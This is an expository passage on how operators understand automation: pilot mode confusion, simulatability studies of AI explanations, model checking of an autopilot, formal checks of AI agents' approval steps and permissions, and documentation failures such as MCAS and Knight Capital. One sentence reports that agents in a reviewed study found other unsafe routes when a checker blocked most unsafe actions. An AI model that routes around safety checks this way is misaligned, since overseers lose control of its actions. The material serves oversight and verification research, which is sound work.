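Pilots in both studies seem to have known less than they thought. Only eight of the pilots Mauro and colleagues surveyed said they knew a small or very small amount about aircraft automation. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but explained the events no better. However, pilots who rated the system as more predictable tended to give better explanations.

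Sarter and Woods inferred overconfidence because their pilots had more problems, and worse ones, than earlier surveys had led them to expect, especially among the experienced pilots. They did not record confidence for each answer. Some of the pilots were surprised themselves, and one commented after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Other people share this overconfidence with pilots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who take advice from chatbots, describes a classic finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. People feel they know how everyday objects such as bicycles and zips work, but their confidence falls sharply when they have to explain them in detail. This is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

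Experience doesn't necessarily correct the illusion. Pilots can keep to a few methods they know well, and they rarely face situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge. *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research (Mumaw, 2000), described pilots as having a limited set of procedures and no framework for reasoning about what the system would do. They were expected to learn the rest during regular airline service, where they had no teacher and the automation could seem inconsistent.

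Mumaw also described a study that could distinguish pilots who miss a false mode indication because they never look at it from those who look and see nothing wrong. Twenty pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 while the researchers tracked their eye movements and sometimes falsified a mode indication. The pilots then took a test of their mental models. Better displays or scanning habits might help the first group, but the second group needs to know what the indication should have been.

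### Do explanations help people predict AI models?

Operators of an AI model have no written rules to look up, but they may have an explanation from the model itself or a separate tool. Researchers often judge these explanations by simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's output. If people predict better with an explanation than without it, the explanation has improved their mental model.

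*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates the idea with a user who asks a language model whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user will expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its answer is correct, but its explanation misled the user about how it would answer.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an influential early study, reports four experiments with 3,800 people on a much simpler model, a formula for estimating apartment prices in New York. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the formula would predict for each apartment and stated their confidence before they saw the answer. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and only some participants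 could see it. People who saw the two-fact formula predicted its output best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst.

The researchers ended with two unusual apartments, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it by adding $350,000 for every bathroom. When participants estimated its price themselves, those who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the difference, so the visible formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. An operator who can predict a system may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong, so a test should measure both abilities.

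A language model's explanations can raise people's confidence in predicting its behavior much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question. Participants predicted once after seeing the model's answer to the original question, and again after seeing its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers out of 700. The study had no comparison group that predicted twice without an explanation, so some of this small gain may have come from thinking again.

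The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question, but they could also mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers. Questions that reversed an assumption in the original were the hardest. Participants got 36% of these right without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

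*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved problems with an AI's help. Adding explanations to the AI's answers raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

The explanation's accuracy also matters. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or B. A highlighted region supposedly showed which part of the graph the AI had used. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew its rule: a peak in the relevant region meant A and a valley meant B. The highlighting overlapped that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

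Average accuracy was 69% with perfect highlighting, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would have scored 50%. In the group with perfect highlighting, some people worked out how to use the highlighting and others stayed close to chance. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so its results cannot show how much even the perfect version helped.

Of the 23 people in that group who correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the highlighting without knowing why it worked. An auditor should therefore ask operators to explain their predictions as well as make them. Asking whether they feel they understand the system is much less useful. In the group with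 the worst highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted its answers barely better than chance.

### When AI models take the test

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have AI models make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models would then predict its judgment of a patient who differed in one or two respects.

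They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% recovers 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%, though they faced different questions and an older model.

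Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as the model's own. Much of the gain may therefore come from any sensible account of the case, and only a small part from information the model has about itself.

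These results may not carry over to human operators, so an organisation that wants to know what its operators understand has to test them. Hong and Roth also used AI predictors, whose accuracy improved by about 15 to 30 points with explanations, compared with two points for people. On the questions people answered, the AI predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

AI predictors can also score well without learning anything about the model they are predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked them to predict how a model had classified texts, half of which it had classified wrongly. Always choosing the correct class would have scored 50%. Without any examples or explanations of the model's behaviour, the predictors still scored above 70% on several sets of texts. They seem to have classified the texts themselves and often made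 the same mistakes as the model.

Human operators can take the same shortcut by predicting what a sensible system would do. These predictions fail when the system does something that isn't sensible, so Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong. For example, a tester could ask the travel agent's operator what the agent will do when a request leaves out the departure airport. A question about a complete request would mostly test whether the operator knows how to book a flight.

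A test can also give away its answers. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" to stop the shortcut, but then an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label beat every real method. In the simulator, three pilots realised that they should disconnect the autothrottle only when the instructor asked whether they would, and nobody would have asked in a real abandoned takeoff. Reusing questions causes the same problem, because operators can remember the answers without being able to work out new ones.

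### Predicting the effect of a change

Operators of AI models often need to know whether changing the instructions will change the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on odd behaviours that occurred naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to state the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called two of its inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

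They then had a stronger AI model predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading that model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The tools often identified both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but their output almost never stated that one caused the other. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts.

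Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. An operator can therefore check a prediction against the actual result. Because the model's responses vary, the operator should predict how many of 30 runs will show the behaviour before the edit and how many of 30 will show it after, and then do the runs.

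## Comparing the design with operators' expectations by computer

Tests with people can cover only a few situations. But if a system is small enough to describe completely, a computer can check every state the system can reach for differences between what the system does and what an operator would expect.

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, demonstrated this comparison on an autopilot. He wrote one description of how the autopilot behaves and another of how a pilot might reasonably think it behaves. A program then applied the same events to both, in every possible order, until they disagreed.

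Both descriptions are state machines, which list the states a system can be in and the rules by which events move it between them. A lamp with a push button has two states, on and off, and one rule, that a press switches it between them. An invariant is a condition that should hold in every state the system can reach. Rushby's invariant was that the pilot's belief matches the autopilot's state. Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states for one that violates an invariant. If there is one, the program prints the events that lead to it, called an error trace. Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a model checker from Stanford University.

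### A climb past 5,000 feet

The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned a landing and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture. While capture is armed, the autopilot will end the climb at the selected altitude. The captain also selected vertical speed mode, with a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

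Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode, which climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Three seconds later the autopilot changed by itself to a mode labelled ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This change also disarmed capture, because ALT CAP was now performing it. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, and nothing now limited the climb.

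As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and then disarmed without a command.

### Two variables and a belief

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, ALT CAP or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed. He left out numerical altitudes and speeds because the surprise depends only on the order of events.

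A third variable records whether the pilot expects the autopilot to capture the altitude. Rushby assumed the pilot has a simple mental model in which the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. In this model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. Such a pilot may know about ALT CAP but regard it as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.

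Six rules change the variables:

- **The pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold (three rules).** The pitch mode changes to the one selected.
- **The pilot presses the capture button.** Capture switches between armed and not armed, and the pilot's expectation switches with it.
- **The aircraft nears the selected altitude.** If capture is armed, the pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and capture disarms. The pilot's expectation stays the same.
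- **The aircraft reaches the selected altitude.** If capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP, the pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture is off. The pilot stops expecting a capture.

The autopilot will level the aircraft off if capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP, so the invariant is:

pilot expects capture = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is ALT CAP)

The rules allow events in any order, including physically impossible orders, such as reaching the altitude before getting near it, so the analyst does not have to describe the flight itself. If none of these sequences breaks the invariant, no possible flight does. But some reported errors may be false alarms, which the analyst has to recognise and remove by adding detail.

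Murφ took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot expects it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

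The pilot's prediction is still correct after the third line, but whether it is correct now depends on a mode missing from the pilot's mental model. The next selection makes the prediction wrong, as it did in the simulator.

### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Everett Palmer of NASA had already analysed this incident by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made the change and ran the search again, and it found a new error after only two events. The pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold, perhaps to pause the climb. The repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects capture to work when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, but they had warned that their repair might conflict with other things the autopilot should do.

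Rushby then let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it. In the third error trace, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses the button again to cancel. Capture disarms and the pilot expects the climb to continue, but the autopilot is already in ALT CAP and levels off.

Rushby thought the best solution to this was not obvious and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. The search then ended without an error after exploring seven states and firing rules 41 times. The three variables have 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2), but only seven can now occur. Six rules in each of seven states would give 42 firings, but the new restriction on the button removes one.

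However, the last repair restricts the pilot's expectation as well as the autopilot, so the model now assumes that pilots know the button does nothing during ALT CAP. A pilot who did not know this would still be surprised, but the search could not reveal the problem because the model does not include such pilots.

The autopilot in this example has only eight combinations of pitch mode and capture, and a reader can read all its rules in a minute or two. It still produced three different surprises, one of them caused by a repair that two experts had proposed. Rushby did not know whether the rules matched those of the real MD-88, so the repairs are not advice about that aircraft.

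### A light for a forgetful pilot

Rushby next added a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment, to represent someone who misremembers whether capture is armed. This caused numerous errors. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot correct the expectation from the light before every action. The search now required agreement only after the pilot's own actions, when the pilot needs to know what they have done, and it found no errors. In this final version of the autopilot, only a forgetful pilot needs the light, and always checking it prevents these surprises.

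The simulator already had a similar indication. When the autopilot entered ALT CAP, the word ALT disappeared from the window that showed what was armed. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon to notice the change. The pilot in the model always looks at the light, has time to do so and reads it correctly. The search can therefore show that a display contains enough information, but not that a busy person will notice and understand it.

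### Checking manuals and measuring complexity

Rushby suggested writing an operating manual as a state machine and comparing it with the real system in the same way. An airline could also compare what pilots learned on an Airbus A320 with how an A340 behaves, and focus their conversion training on the differences.

In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues in Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried this kind of comparison. They used an MD-11 pilot's guide to describe what a pilot would expect during descent, then compared this with a specification of the automation. They found that the definitions of "cruise" and "early descent" were ambiguous and that the conditions for moving from one to the other differed. They did not have the real design and made up much of the specification, so the errors can't be attributed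 to the actual MD-11.

Rushby also proposed judging a system's complexity by the smallest mental model that can keep track of it. With the original autopilot, a pilot has to distinguish at least three situations: capture is off, capture is armed, or the aircraft is already levelling off. If even the smallest adequate model has many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. The size of this model is a more useful measure than the number of components or settings, because operators can ignore many of those. However, Rushby did not say how many states would be too many, or test whether the measure predicts pilots' errors.

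### Looking for error-prone features

Leveson's group also developed a method that does not require a guess about what the operator believes. They search a design for features that have often confused operators, in six categories:

- **Ambiguous interfaces:** the same entry or display can mean different things.
- **Inconsistent behaviour:** similar tasks need different actions.
- **Indirect mode changes:** the automation changes mode by itself.
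- **Operator authority limits:** the automation restricts what the operator can make it do.
- **Unintended side effects:** an action has an extra effect that the operator did not anticipate.
- **Lack of appropriate feedback:** the operator cannot tell what the automation is doing or about to do.

The change to ALT CAP is an indirect mode change, and Leveson and Palmer found the problem by looking for such changes. Rodriguez and colleagues give another example from their partly invented descent system. If the aircraft is too fast as it approaches an altitude with a speed limit, the automation stops the descent until the speed drops to three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears, but the mode display stays the same, so pilots have no direct indication that the automation has changed mode. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing when the descent stops and resumes.

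*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) points out that designers cannot remove every indirect mode change without losing the benefits of automation. An autopilot that levels off automatically, for example, has to change mode on its own. The changes that most need attention are those the operator cannot see and those that, like the change to ALT CAP, alter the effect of the operator's next command.

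Joshi and colleagues used computers to search for such features in a larger flight guidance specification. They started with 19 known ways to enter roll mode, a default mode that pilots never select directly, and tried to prove that there were no others. The proof failed and revealed two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had been unable to list them all.

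They also found that whether pressing one switch turned off the mode indications depended on a setting shown only on the other pilot's display. They called this a hidden mode, because the system's response depends on something the operator may not see. They thought this one probably did not cause significant confusion.

Searching for features can turn up many that would never confuse anyone, so pilots and engineers still have to review the results. Rushby's method produces a specific sequence that ends in a wrong prediction, but only for the mental model that the analyst wrote down. It makes sense to use both. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Leveson's group, adapts a wider method of risk analysis that considers people and organisations as well as software.

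### Testing a redesigned display

After an analysis shows that a display is inadequate, a test with operators can show whether a new one helps. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, a NASA report by Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), presents a mode display for the MD-11 designed from a formal description of the aircraft's guidance software, which had 289 rules for choosing targets and control modes.

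The existing display showed how the autopilot was controlling the aircraft. For example, PITCH and IDLE meant that it was controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, with the engines at idle. This combination covered more than three different behaviours. In one, the aircraft was beyond its planned descent path and flew faster to get back to it. In another, the planned path was too steep, and the aircraft held its speed until the path became shallower. On the display, the two differed only in target speed. The new display named the behaviour, showing LATE DESCENT or DESCENT OVERSPEED.

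The researchers divided 27 MD-11 pilots into three groups. The first group flew with the existing display. The second used the same display but had taken a computer course of about two hours on the guidance software the evening before. The third took the course and used the new display. During a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle, the researchers stopped the simulator eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The pilots also assembled the mode display they expected to see after the next change.

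| Task | Existing display | Existing display and course | New display and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describe the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describe the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

The group with the new display did significantly better overall than the group with neither the display nor the course. The course alone had no significant effect, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

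The new display probably helped less than these scores suggest. To assemble the next display, pilots with the new display chose one behaviour name, while the others chose two control modes, so the researchers counted the single answer twice to make the totals comparable. The questions about the current and next situations also used the new display's names for behaviours. On the other hand, the pilots with the new display had the least MD-11 experience, averaging 604 hours, compared with 1,672 in the group that had neither the display nor the course. Feary and colleagues concluded that pilots need both the course and the display, but they did not test the display without the course.

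### Where the comparison fails

Rushby accepted that nobody can read an operator's mental model directly, and proposed using plausible models based on training material and expert advice. A search that finds no errors therefore rules out surprises only for operators whose beliefs match the model. Prediction tests can supply more realistic beliefs. For example, most of Sarter and Woods' pilots made the same mistake with the autothrottle, and an analyst could write that mistake into the state machine that represents the pilot.

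An analyst can also leave out the part of the system that matters. On the 737 MAX, pulling back the control column did not stop MCAS, because the design disabled a switch under the cockpit floor while MCAS was active. Barshi and colleagues' small diagram of this switch makes the problem obvious, and they argue that designers could have responded with a clear mode indication, an alert or training. But they drew it after two crashes, when they knew which switch to examine. Before the Apache failure, the engineers would probably have left the update process out of a model of their test server, because they did not know the two were connected.

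Large systems are also harder to search. Rushby reported that analysts of computer hardware routinely explored tens of millions of states, but Joshi and colleagues note that the number of states can still grow too large for model checking. Proof programs avoid this limit but take more skill to use. A trained neural network has no short list of rules from which to build an exact state machine.

### Permissions and approval steps of AI agents

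Analysts can still describe the conventional software around an AI model, including the agent's permissions, the stages of its task and the points where it must ask for approval. They can treat the AI model as free to choose any action the software allows, much as Rushby allowed events in any order. The travel agent's operator could use such a search to establish that no purchase can bypass the approval step, but not to predict how often the agent would choose the wrong departure city.

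Some developers already build agents this way. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, the planning agent begins in an analysis state. When it needs information or a review, it moves to a state where it asks a human. It passes on its plan only after an engineer approves it, which doesn't guarantee that the plan is good.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such workflows before anyone runs them. Its program reads the possible steps from the agent's code and searches every path through them. In one example, an email assistant handles urgent and normal messages separately, but a developer has forgotten to connect the step that drafts normal replies to the step that sends them. Normal replies would go unsent without any warning, and a test using only urgent messages would miss the error. To check whether an agent could use a sensitive tool, such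 as one that deletes accounts, without human approval, the program removes every approval step and looks for a path that still reaches the tool.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test the program, which found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. The researchers had included defects deliberately, and some of the ten were low-risk tasks that arguably needed no approval, so these figures do not measure how common the problems are in practice. The program can also misidentify steps. In one of the four agent-building frameworks it supports, it identifies an approval step by the word "human" in the name. It checks workflows against written policies rather than an operator's beliefs, but an operator can write an expectation as a policy and test it.

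Even two permissions can surprise an operator. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete two items, A and B. Its first permission allows one deletion of B, and its second allows one deletion of A. The software uses the first permission on the list that fits, so the agent can delete A and then B. If the operator widens the first permission to cover either item, deleting A uses it up, leaving only the permission to delete A. The agent then can't delete B, but it can delete A again. An operator would naturally expect a wider permission to allow everything the old one did.

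Shivakumar and colleagues built a program that checks whether every sequence of actions allowed under the old permissions remains possible under the new ones. They tried it on 51 changes they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the other 30. A change that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, if an agent may send a report only once, raising the limit to two preserves everything it could do before but also lets it send a second copy. The operator has to check separately for actions that should never happen.

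These guarantees also depend on the tools doing only what their descriptions say, which the program cannot check. The program can confirm that a reviewer approved an action but not that the reviewer was right, and it cannot enforce a rule that the operator forgot to write.

Operators usually state their expectations in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formal rules. *FAVA* (2026) uses a language model to turn a request into structured permissions, and its formal guarantee covers only the steps after that translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify and check what agents do. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The reviewers rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very weak and expect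 further studies to produce substantially different figures. Until translation is more reliable, someone who knows the task should read the formal rules before anyone relies on a check that uses them.

Rules that cover only individual actions can also miss the larger risk. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a system blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

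## Documenting automation and keeping the documents true

Checking a design against a policy or an operator's beliefs requires an accurate description of what the automation does. Operators also need that description in their daily work, and investigators need it after a failure. Because the automation keeps changing, a correct description may soon become wrong.

### From inventory to test

The first step is to list every automated process and the person responsible for it. A list made from memory will have gaps, because people forget about automation that runs without trouble. An operator can find many of the missing processes by checking the schedules that start programs at fixed times, the accounts that software uses to log in, and any changes to the system in the past month that no person made. The list should also include unused programs that could still run.

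The second step is to describe how each process behaves, and the third is to record what it depends on and what it is allowed to change. In the Apache case, an entry for the update process could have read "every ten minutes, installs whatever the recipe specifies on every server". An engineer who looked up the recipe before editing it would have seen the connection that the team missed. The entry should cover everything the process has permission to change. A script that normally deletes old log files may run under an account that can delete any file, so a mistyped folder name could make it delete the wrong ones.

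The fourth step is to tie the description to a specific version of the program and its settings. For an AI agent, this includes the model and its instructions. Teams can keep the description in the same place as the code, so that a reviewer sees both when either changes.

Finally, someone who did not write the description should test it by using it alone to predict what the process will do. A wrong prediction means the description is wrong or unclear, or the process has a fault. If the rules are few enough, a model checker can compare a manual with the system in every situation, as Rushby suggested.

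### Four questions for each mode

Mauro and colleagues concluded from their survey that pilots need to know four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The same questions work for other kinds of automation. Here they are for an imaginary script that adds and removes web servers as traffic changes:

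| Question | Entry for the script |
|---|---|
| What does it control? | The number of web servers, from 4 to 20. It does not control the database. |
| Which data does it use? | The servers' average processor use, which it reads from the monitoring service every minute. |
| What target does it pursue? | Average processor use between 40% and 70%. |
| What happens when it reaches the target? | It leaves the number of servers alone. |
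| What happens when it misses the target? | Above 70% for five minutes, it adds two servers. Below 40% for ten minutes, it removes one. At 20 servers it stops adding and alerts the engineer on call. If it gets no data, it changes nothing and alerts the engineer. |

With ten servers at 72%, for example, the script adds two, which brings the average down to 60% if the traffic stays the same.

The last row takes the most work, because the author has to find out what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose the code treated missing data as 0%. If the monitoring service failed at a busy time, the script would remove a server every ten minutes, shrinking a fleet of 12 to four in 80 minutes. The row on data can also expose a gap, such as the load that the scaling rules ignored in the GitHub outage.

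### The function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX pilot manuals did not describe MCAS. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct what the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had available instead.

As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Seconds later, alerts appeared because the altitude and airspeed readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. A faulty sensor on the left side, which measured the angle of the oncoming air, caused all of this, but the crew had to work out for themselves which side was wrong. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

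The crew then retracted the flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing. This armed MCAS without their knowledge, and it soon began to push the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly extended again, which kept MCAS from reactivating. Barshi and colleagues write that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but someone raised them again.

An entry for MCAS that answered the four questions could have been short. MCAS controls the stabiliser on the tail, uses the sensor on one side, and is meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737. If the sensor wrongly indicates a steep angle, MCAS pushes the nose down repeatedly while the flaps are up, and pulling back on the column does not stop it. Pilots who remembered the entry would have had a reason to leave the flaps out.

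A manual entry added after an accident is hard to recall when the control column is shaking. The crew of the second 737 MAX to crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. The missing description had put the Lion Air crew at a serious disadvantage, but adding it to the manual did not make the aircraft safe, because MCAS still acted on false readings from a single sensor.

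### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had an incomplete and partly inaccurate written description of its trading controls. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running software that staff believed they had replaced. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

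Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS, so Power Peg would no longer stop when it should. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

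In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code for the programme was supposed to replace Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

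At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

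Staff tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

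Knight's documentation had been flawed for a year. In 2011, its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A later draft left out a trading group that produced a large share of the firm's orders. Knight did not add another trading desk to the description until July 2012, after that desk had made erroneous trades for months. According to the SEC, staff who were supposed to evaluate the controls first had to spend considerable time correcting the description.

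Better paperwork of this kind might have led someone to ask about SMARS, but even a perfect list of controls would not have shown which code was on the eighth server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and noted that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter.

### Configuration drift and change control

Knight's eighth server is an example of configuration drift, a difference between a system's actual setup and the one its operators intended or recorded. Drift can begin when an installation fails, someone restores an old backup, or an engineer makes an emergency repair by hand and forgets to write it down.

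To detect mismatches, operators store an approved version of each file and setting and have a program compare it with what is actually on each machine. The program can do this quickly with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If two files differ by even one character, their hashes will almost certainly differ. At Knight, the hash of the SMARS code on the eighth server would have differed from the hash on the other seven.

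The machines have to be compared with the approved version as well as with one another, because they may all have drifted in the same way. The comparison with the approved version also has to cover everything that affects behaviour, since two servers with identical files can behave differently if one has a different setting in memory or receives different data. The October before the losses at Knight, one of its trading desks quoted prices on Monday morning using data left over from a weekend test, an error that cost nearly $7.5 million and that a comparison of program files would not have found.

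A program that finds a difference can correct it automatically or report it to a person. Automatic correction is faster, but it will undo an emergency repair that nobody recorded, and it can spread a faulty setting to every machine, as in the Apache case. A reasonable compromise is to correct a few machines at a time and stop if any fails.

Change control is meant to prevent drift. Before a change, someone writes down what will change, on which machines, what effect they expect and how they will undo it. A second person reviews this. Afterwards, a program checks that every machine has the new version, and someone updates the description. The plan for undoing the change also needs to be tested. Knight's engineers would have learned from such a test that removing the new code reactivated Power Peg.

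### Who or what writes the document

People can write a description of an automated system by hand, or have a program generate one from the running configuration. Teams that use AI agents also write instruction files, which an agent reads at the start of a task. A file for a coding agent might list the commands that run the tests and the folders the agent must not touch.

| Document | What it captures well | What it misses | How it goes stale |
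|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written description | Purpose, reasons, known dangers | Details the author did not know or forgot | Someone changes the system and not the text |
| Document generated from the configuration | The settings in force when the program ran | Why someone chose them, and whether they are right | The system changes before the next run, or gains a part that the program does not read |
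| Instruction file for an AI agent | What the team has asked the agent to do | What the agent actually does | Commands or folders change, or a new model interprets the same words differently |

Generating a document from the system is the best protection against forgetting to update it, but the document will reproduce the system's mistakes. A document generated from Knight's eighth server would have listed Power Peg as installed, and a reader would have needed to know that it should not be there. It therefore makes sense to generate the settings and write their purpose and dangers by hand, so that readers can investigate any disagreement between the two.

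An outdated instruction file can do more damage than an outdated manual, because the agent may act on it. For example, if the file uses an old name for the test database and that name now belongs to the live database, the agent may delete real data. Operators should put changes to the file through change control, as part of the automation, but should not treat the file as evidence of the agent's behaviour. The instruction "never delete customer records" only records what someone asked for, while the permissions on the agent's account determine whether it can delete them.

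### What suppliers say about AI models and agents

An operator who buys an AI agent depends on the supplier for much of the agent's documentation. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight about safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety and evaluation items (56%). The share missing was highest for agents that automate business processes, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

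A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system and reports on its safety tests. Only four of the 30 agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers more often publish a card for the underlying model, which is a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

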